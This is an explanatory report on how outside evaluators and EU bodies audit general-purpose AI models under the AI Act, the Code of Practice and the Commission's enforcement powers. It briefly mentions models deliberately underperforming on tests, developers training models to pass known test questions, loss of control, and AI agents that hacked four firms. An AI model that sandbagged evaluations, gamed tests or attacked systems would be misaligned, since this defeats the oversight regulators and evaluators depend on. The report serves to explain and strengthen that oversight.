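# Third-party auditing of general-purpose AI models and the roles of public regulators

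## What is audited, who audits it, and which public bodies are involved

Third-party auditing of general-purpose AI means that people outside a company examine its AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and how it builds and safeguards them. The auditors may be a small non-profit working under an agreement with the company, or they may act for a public authority. In the European Union, both kinds of auditor now work alongside the AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes duties on developers of these models and empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to enforce them. Most outside testing began under private agreements, before any European regulator could require it.

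### Models, systems and providers

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, according to *Recital 97* in the preamble to the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A bank that connects GPT-5 to its customer records has built another system on the same model. That system has its own filters and can fail in different ways, so testing one system gives the bank limited information about the other.

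The distinction also decides which rules apply. Rules for systems depend on the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the European Commission publishes online, covers a model that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different downstream products. This includes large language models but not programs that only read chest X-rays. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Act's preamble adds a rule of thumb, which the Commission repeats: a model with at least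 a billion parameters should count if it was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, by learning to predict parts of the data from other parts.

The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, whether for money or free of charge. Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus but left this definition unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. The provider can be based anywhere. A company also places a model on the market when it sells its own product with the model inside. Purely internal use can be exempt from the duties in some cases, but not, on the Commission's reading, when the model is in the Act's most capable class.

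That class is general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. The European Commission's examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and losing control of a model that acts autonomously. Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so the law starts from a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion additions, multiplications and similar calculations), as the Commission's *Article 51* page shows. In early 2025 the Commission reported an estimate that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros.

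The threshold creates a presumption and does not define the class. The Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also move the threshold, and may have to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. That many models would be hard for anyone to examine individually.

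### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might give the model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or spend a week trying prompts that might bypass its safeguards. An audit is broader and checks a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, such as the company's own safety policy or a regulation. For example, if a provider claims that only a few employees can copy its model's weights, an auditor has to check access records and interview staff, because questioning the model can't show whether the claim is true.

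*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by authors from more than two dozen organisations, is the fullest attempt to define the field. It describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Part of an audit is verification, which means checking one specific claim, such as how much computation a training run used. The paper uses "evaluation" for assessments of organisations as well as models. The narrower sense, a test of a model, is closer to the AI Act's usage and keeps model testing distinct from the assessment of organisations.

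The paper's case for auditing whole companies rests on what it calls abstraction errors, where an examiner tests one component and then draws a conclusion about the whole. Risk also comes from the software around a model, the hardware it runs on and how the company makes decisions. It can arise even if the company never releases the model, since developers may use their most dangerous systems only in-house. The paper proposes that auditors examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Testing the model alone would assess the first two reasonably well but reveal very little about whether someone could steal the model's weights.

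Audits in this full sense barely exist. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. They also found that these evaluators did one-off assessments, which focused on models and seldom covered company practices. They propose four levels of assurance, with higher levels requiring the auditor to check more directly and take less on trust. In their view, current practice reaches the lowest level at most.

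### First, second and third parties

Auditors in many industries classify examinations by who carries them out. In a first-party examination, the company examines itself, as when a developer runs its own hacking tests before a release and publishes the scores. In a second-party examination, the examiner has a direct stake as a customer or partner, such as a bank that inspects a model supplier's security before signing a contract. A third-party examination is done by a body that is independent of the company and is not buying from it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out a third-party examination when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their audit levels.

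Some evaluators are hard to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have tested each other's systems. A rival is outside the company it tests, but it has commercial reasons to find fault and perhaps also reasons to go easy on a firm that will test it in return. A third-party evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access, and sometimes for money, could lose that support if its findings displease the developer.

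The AI Act applies the term "third-party" to conformity assessment bodies, which are organisations that test, certify and inspect. It defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk AI system, such as one used in border control, meets the Act's requirements, so these bodies do not certify general-purpose models.

The most obvious reason to use outside auditors is that a developer otherwise judges its own safety claims while racing to release a product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Another reason they give is that close-knit teams miss things. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Publishing more information would not replace outside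 audits, because many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

Audits need to be done by auditors from outside the company, but that is far from sufficient, as cases from other industries show. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work. Enron and Wirecard had outside auditors, and both still collapsed in scandal. The proposal concludes that an auditor that earns most of its income from a few large clients is a poor check on them.

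Another reason for caution about the proposal is that many of its authors work for organisations that carry out or promote this kind of examination. The best-known private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are all represented among the authors, and Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, exists to promote audits of AI companies. These interests are relevant to the authors' view that private bodies should do most of the auditing while governments set standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. They do not make the argument wrong, and the government tests provide evidence that is independent of them.

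They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and cannot match the industry's pace, and that spreading the work around prevents power over AI oversight from being concentrated in one place. Their own survey casts some doubt on the first argument, because it found that some of the experiments with deeper access, including to internal documents and to models' written reasoning, came from collaborations with government institutes. The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't settle how closely the public authority should be involved in the private audit.

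### The public bodies

Several public bodies have some part in this, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission; supervises providers of general-purpose models and enforces their duties |
| AI Board | One representative from each member state; advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts whom the Commission selects; they advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks |
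| Market surveillance authorities | National bodies that check AI systems already on the market |
| Data protection authorities | National bodies that enforce data protection law where AI involves personal data |
| Safety institutes | Government bodies, such as those in the UK and US, that test advanced models, usually by agreement and without enforcement powers |

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, describes a hybrid arrangement in which national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems and the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so when the Office requests documents from a provider, the request comes from the Commission.

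The European AI Office is fairly small for its job. It has more than 125 staff in six units, one of which deals with AI safety and others with matters such as robotics and health (European Commission, *European AI Office*). The scientific panel adds 60 experts, and had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

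National bodies have been slower to appear. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and each was to have a single point of contact. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of these contacts had eight entries for 27 countries, so auditors could not have used it to find a national counterpart in most of the EU.

### When the rules took effect

The duties of providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the relevant articles, shows that the chapter on these models applied a year before the Act's general application date. The article on fines for their providers and the chapter containing the Commission's investigative powers did not apply early. Providers of models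 already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, but it could not compel them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission still describes dialogue as its first tool and says it may use the formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

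The Commission faced an early test of that preference in December 2026, when it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

Private evaluators and a regulator with real powers now examine the same models and companies, but how their roles fit together is far from settled. Open questions include what public bodies may do, alone or alongside someone else's audit, and how an auditor's access and credibility change when a public authority observes the audit without directing it or deciding its result. An auditor's findings have no legal force of their own, so it is also unclear how public bodies' actions or their presence as observers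 affect the provider's legal duties.

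## What EU law requires of model providers, and where outside evaluators come in

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The articles that impose these duties do not require providers to use outside evaluators. The expectation that they will do so comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most leading Western developers have signed.

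### Documentation and notification

Article 53 covers all providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must "draw up and keep up-to-date" technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results. It must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority "upon request", but it does not have to publish it or submit it unasked. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Finally, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

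An outside auditor would find the technical documentation very useful, since it should contain the developer's own test results. But Article 53 gives auditors no right to see it, so they depend on the provider to share it.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta said that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude. In *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Meta's decision on whether to publish the weights would determine how it files in Europe. For these documentation duties, the decision matters only if Muse Wonder is not classed as a model with systemic risk, and Meta's description of the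 model makes that doubtful.

Article 52 sets out how a model enters the systemic-risk class. A provider "shall notify" the Commission once its model meets the Act's condition, according to *Chapter V*, a copy of the articles from the law firm Hannes Snellman. The law presumes that a model meets this condition above 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission publishes a list of models that pose systemic risk, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

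### Does the Act itself require outside evaluators?

The European Union's *Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
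- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify who must do the testing, so a provider whose own staff run every evaluation can comply with it. The 2026 amendments did not change this, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles in between.

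The European Commission's *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, states that the law should require evaluations, in particular before a model first goes on the market, including adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret the articles of a law, but they cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Even if this one were binding, it would not oblige anyone to hire outside evaluators, because it allows the testing to be internal.

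The more natural reading of the Act is that it allows outside evaluation without requiring it. The best argument for an implicit duty relies on the phrase "state of the art". If leading developers routinely have outsiders test whether their models could help someone make a bioweapon, a provider that relies on its own staff may have fallen behind the state of the art. This argument is reasonable but would probably fail, because the phrase describes protocols and tools, not the people who use them, and legislators who wanted external testing had an obvious place to require it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but this power does not oblige the provider to find evaluators of its own.

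### When the Code calls for outside evaluation

The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, does contain such a rule. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, help providers meet Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. Its signatories make ten commitments that correspond to Article 55.

Under this chapter, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and assess the model again. They must always consider four risks:

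- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model at the analysis stage, in addition to testing by their own teams. This commitment applies to each risk separately, so a company may need one evaluator who knows hacking and another who knows biology.

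After release, signatories must repeat the full assessment when something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, such as further training or a serious incident. They must also repeat it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. They also run lighter tests at set points during development, but the Code does not require outside evaluators for these.

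The rule has two exceptions, and the provider decides in the first instance whether either of them applies.

#### Models similar to one already considered safe

A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

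The signatory then compares the two models. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, and it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

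The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight AI developers, overstates what this exception requires when it summarises it as covering models "already proven comparably safe". Under the Code, a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it, and the company runs the benchmarks itself. Still, the exception should not help a developer whose model is clearly more capable than its predecessors, which is where outside testing matters most. It should mainly be useful for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models.

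#### No qualified evaluator available

The second exception applies when a signatory tries to appoint qualified evaluators and fails. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It can then go ahead without outside evaluators, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

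This is a weak safeguard, because a missing evaluation need not delay the release and the company itself decides how much extra caution the gap calls for. The exception could also become common. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote in a statement on it that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the Commission leaves the threshold where it is, many more companies will seek evaluators, and more of them could truthfully report that they found none. Small companies can ask the AI Office for support, but the Code does not commit the Office to finding them an evaluator.

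### What access evaluators get

Signatories promise outside evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", by the same standard that applies to their own testing teams. The Code gives examples of what this can include:

- the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and other technical data
- its written reasoning, or chain of thought
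- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests
- relevant training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and earlier test results
- enough computing power and engineering support to run the tests properly.

The version without refusals matters because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model has a dangerous skill.

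The Code is most concrete about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Much of the rest is qualified by the words "as appropriate", and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, criticise the Code for not specifying what appropriate access means in practice. The criticism is fair, because a company could give an evaluator four weeks with a nearly finished model and no view of its internals, and argue that this was appropriate for the risk. However, the company would have to describe that access to the AI Office, which could disagree.

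The Code also bars the company from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs during a test without their express permission. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train the model to pass.

Once the model is on the market, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chain of thought and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. They normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules allow researchers whom the company did not seek out to test the model, but only after its release.

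### How outside findings reach the AI Office

An external evaluator's work enters the regulatory process mainly through the model report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Under the Code, the signatory must include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Including a report does not mean endorsing it, and evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings. The signatory must also explain why it chose those evaluators, what access and resources they had, and whether and how their input affected its decision to go ahead. A signatory that used no external evaluators must justify relying on one of the exceptions.

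Evaluators can also describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office when the company submits its report, as an alternative to the company's own description. This is useful because evaluators may be less inclined than the company to call two weeks with a restricted model adequate. This option does not cover everything they might want to tell the regulator.

The AI Office normally gets the model report by the day the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding, including how outside evaluators influenced them, but it need not include the evaluators' reports. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the Office receives those reports.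 Companies publish a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary needs to describe the results only at a high level.

Under this process, a company that disagrees with an evaluator's critical report can still release the model, as long as it explains its decision.

The Code also requires much less outside scrutiny of companies than of models. Signatories review their own compliance with their safety frameworks, at least once a year after a model goes on the market. A company without adequate in-house security expertise commits to having independent outsiders check that its protections work. Otherwise, the Code mentions third-party auditors only as bodies a company may assign some responsibility to, "if available". In Brundage and colleagues' terms, this is mostly outside evaluation of a component, with no general audit of the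 organisation.

### How the rule changed during drafting

The first draft, from November 2024, gave the regulator a more active role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes the draft as committing signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". Under that wording, a developer could have met its commitment partly by letting the AI Office test the model before release.

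The final Code keeps independent testing before release but no longer names the AI Office as a tester. The Office instead receives the results, can ask for more samples of a model's test answers, and may support small companies. The Code does not prevent a public body such as a safety institute from acting as the external evaluator, but it does not suggest this either. The drafters also replaced the vague word "sufficient" with a general rule, two exceptions and a duty to justify using either exception, which makes compliance easier for a regulator to check.

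The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final version has ten. By the third draft, the drafters had dropped the idea of performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

It is less clear who pushed to remove the AI Office as a tester. In their statement, the chairs credited feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they did not attribute particular changes to anyone. Providers may have objected to showing an unreleased model to the body that could later fine them. Other possible explanations don't involve lobbying. The Act already gives the Commission a formal power to evaluate models, so a parallel role in a voluntary code could have caused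 confusion. The Office was also short of staff. The chairs recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that the Commission would lose talent to bodies like the UK AI Security Institute if it used its ordinary hiring process.

### What signing the Code does legally

No provider has to sign a code of practice. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider "rely on" one to demonstrate compliance until the publication of a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a recognised standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither a code nor such a standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

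Complying with a harmonised standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. The Commission would assume that the provider complies unless it had grounds to conclude otherwise. Following the Code gives no such presumption. Under the Code's terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore accept that a company had kept every commitment in the Code and still find that it had not adequately mitigated a systemic risk.

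The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus now makes such assessments the Commission's task, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. When the Commission invited companies to sign, it promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the Code (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

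A signatory that ignores the Code's rule on outside evaluators breaks a commitment, but Article 55 contains no such rule. The signatory probably can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it evaluated the model properly, and has to persuade the Commission some other way. A company that never signed the Code has to do so from the start. It could argue that its internal testing is good enough, although the Commission will probably ask why it did less than its competitors.

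### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as having signed the whole Code, without explaining the difference. These include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to ensure they apply the Code consistently.

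The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much outside evaluation the Code will produce, because the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and many signatories are small firms that may never train a model with systemic risk. The eight developers in the Future of Life Institute comparison are a more useful sample. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have accepted the chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not listed as signatories.

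Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join, as Bertuzzi reported. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says and Meta offers it in the EU, Meta will almost certainly have to notify the Commission and meet the requirements of Article 55 by its own methods. Meta can decide, at least initially, whether those methods include outside evaluators.

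## How the Commission evaluates a model itself

A provider can choose not to use outside evaluators, but it cannot refuse an evaluation by the Commission. Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers to examine a model and fine its provider, along with the provider's procedural rights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of binding rules that the Act requires the Commission to adopt, gives the detailed procedure. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did.

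The table lists the steps in their usual order.

| Step | Article | Can the Commission skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Yes, when it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Structured dialogue with the provider | 91, 92 and 93 | Yes, at every stage |
| Consultation of the AI Board | 92 | Not before an evaluation |
| Decision requesting access to the model | 92 | Yes, if it can test the model without the provider's help |
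| Evaluation by staff or appointed experts | 92 | Not before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk |
| Requested measures or binding commitments | 93 | Yes, a fine does not depend on them |
| Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | 101 | Not before a fine |
| Fine | 101 | Yes |

### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any other information needed to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

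Article 91 applies only to providers. The Commission can therefore ask a provider for any report it received from an external evaluator, but can't use this article to make the evaluator hand over its notes.

McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews, so it is unclear whether an employee could refuse.

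#### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

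Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

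By Virkkunen's account, the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies secure their models and physical infrastructure, and in particular how they stop people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions.

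The Commission asks about external evaluators even though Article 55 does not require a provider to have any. If the provider signed the Code of Practice, the Commission can compare its answer with the description of evaluators' access in its model report. If the provider did not sign, the answer would help the Commission judge whether its alternative methods are adequate.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) had set out two ways for the Office to begin. It could ask every signatory of the Code to show how it was keeping its commitments, which would establish a routine baseline, or it could wait for a specific failure. The Commission did something in between, leaving out companies it already knew well. This was a sensible way to save staff time, but the Commission may not have comparable answers from all the leading developers.

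Euractiv reported that if a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the provider then risks a fine. Article 101 does not require a second request, so a provider cannot count on one.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can use this ground for any general-purpose model, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, for example because the provider sent test scores without explaining how it ran the tests. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, and the Commission does not have to ask for documents first. These investigations typically follow an alert from the scientific panel, but do not require one.

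On either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates. It does not need the Board's agreement.

The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, to learn about its internal testing and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this dialogue to be compulsory, arguing that a company's existing documents and processes might settle the Commission's concerns without more intrusive access. The Commission left it optional. BSA's argument will sometimes hold, and the Office can hold a dialogue when it expects one to help, but a compulsory dialogue would have given an uncooperative provider an easy way to delay an evaluation.

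CCIA Europe (2026), another technology industry association, asked the Commission to state that access to a model is a last resort. Article 92 partly supports this position for compliance checks, where the documents must first prove insufficient. It does not support the position for investigations of systemic risk, and the final regulation does not include the statement CCIA Europe requested.

### What access the Commission can demand

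The Commission requests access by a decision that specifies the technical means and the deadline. The decision can include minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a provider cannot offer a connection too slow for serious testing. Under the implementing regulation, access may include:

- an application programming interface (API), through which software sends prompts to the model and receives its answers
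- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system during a test.

The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can ask for more. This is far more than most external evaluators get. This access matters because tests through an API alone can miss some risks, such as a model deliberately underperforming.

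The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft's list of access types, which is almost the same as the final one. CCIA Europe wanted the API to be the preferred method of access. BSA wanted the Commission to remove source code, weights and employee-level access from the list.

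BSA's objection to source code access could not succeed, since Article 92 itself mentions source code. Its case against access to model weights is stronger. Weights are a prime target for criminals and hostile states, and a European demand for them could encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security. BSA also pointed out that the Code of Practice does not require companies to give evaluators the weights, and argued that a secure environment under the developer's control would be enough.

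The seriousness of the security risk depends on how the Commission uses the power. A copy of the weights on a Commission server would be another target for theft, but the regulation does not require a copy to leave the company, and evaluators could work on the provider's hardware. The comparison with the Code is less convincing because the Code covers evaluators who work with the company's agreement, whereas a regulator may have to examine a company that does not want it to find anything.

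The final regulation kept the whole list but added that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This partly addresses BSA's complaint that nothing in the draft tied the scope of access to its purpose. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, had asked for the stricter wording "necessary and proportionate". It also objected that providers could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply, and the final regulation does not add a way to do so.

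BSA also noted that a provider may have no right to give the Commission access to the infrastructure its model runs on. Many models run on cloud platforms that the provider does not own, and thousands of independent users may run an openly published model on their own machines. BSA asked for access to be limited to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the final text does not contain this limit. The omission should matter little for openly published models, because the Commission can download the weights and run the model itself. It could matter more for a closed model on a rented cloud.

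Among the comments that asked for more access, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, requested explicit access to versions of a model with and without its safety measures. The final text does not mention versions without safety measures, but employee-level access probably covers them at any company whose own testers use them. The regulation also forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

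#### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record what the Commission does with the model, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This rule makes it harder for the provider to adapt its model to the tests, as do the Code's limits on storing evaluators' prompts. Uuk welcomed the rule for that reason.

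Both industry associations opposed switching off logs. Companies keep logs to detect intruders, and CCIA Europe argued that switching them off could conflict with the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect its model, and with data protection and financial rules. BSA was concerned that without logs, a provider could not check that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. It suggested that the provider and the Commission agree on a logging protocol.

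The draft would have let the Commission order companies to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text keeps only "disable", a small concession. The industry's objection still has some merit, because unrecorded access to a company's most sensitive systems is a security weakness no matter who has that access. One solution would be for a separate security team or a third party to keep the logs where the people who develop the model cannot see them. The words "to the extent necessary" allow for this, but the Commission does not have to accept it.

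### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can use AI Office staff or appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. It has four ways to find experts:

- It can publish an open call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria.
- It can use such a call to set up a standing list, and then pick from the list without a further procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
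- It can buy the evaluation through public procurement, under the EU's financial rules.

The standing list could prove the most useful of these, since an evaluation that follows an incident can't wait for a new selection procedure.

CCIA Europe objected to the Commission appointing experts directly from the panel, because a member could end up evaluating a model that the panel had warned about. The concern is reasonable, but Article 92 expressly allows these appointments, and an implementing regulation could not easily have ruled them out. The Commission could avoid the problem by not appointing members who worked on the alert.

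The association also worried that one expert might evaluate several competing companies and leak their secrets. The Commission did not prohibit experts from evaluating competitors, but it has to consider an expert's previous appointments, along with any contracts with providers over at least the past 12 months. A ban would have been impractical because, as Christoph notes, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

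The Commission changed the rules on experts after the consultation. CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not formally object to an expert. Providers can now submit "reasoned observations" if they think an expert does not meet the Act's criteria, but they have no veto. The Commission may end an appointment on this basis only if the observations show "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. Uuk had asked for declarations of interest, which are now compulsory, and for a duty to dismiss experts who lose their independence. The final regulation allows the Commission to dismiss such experts but does not require it to.

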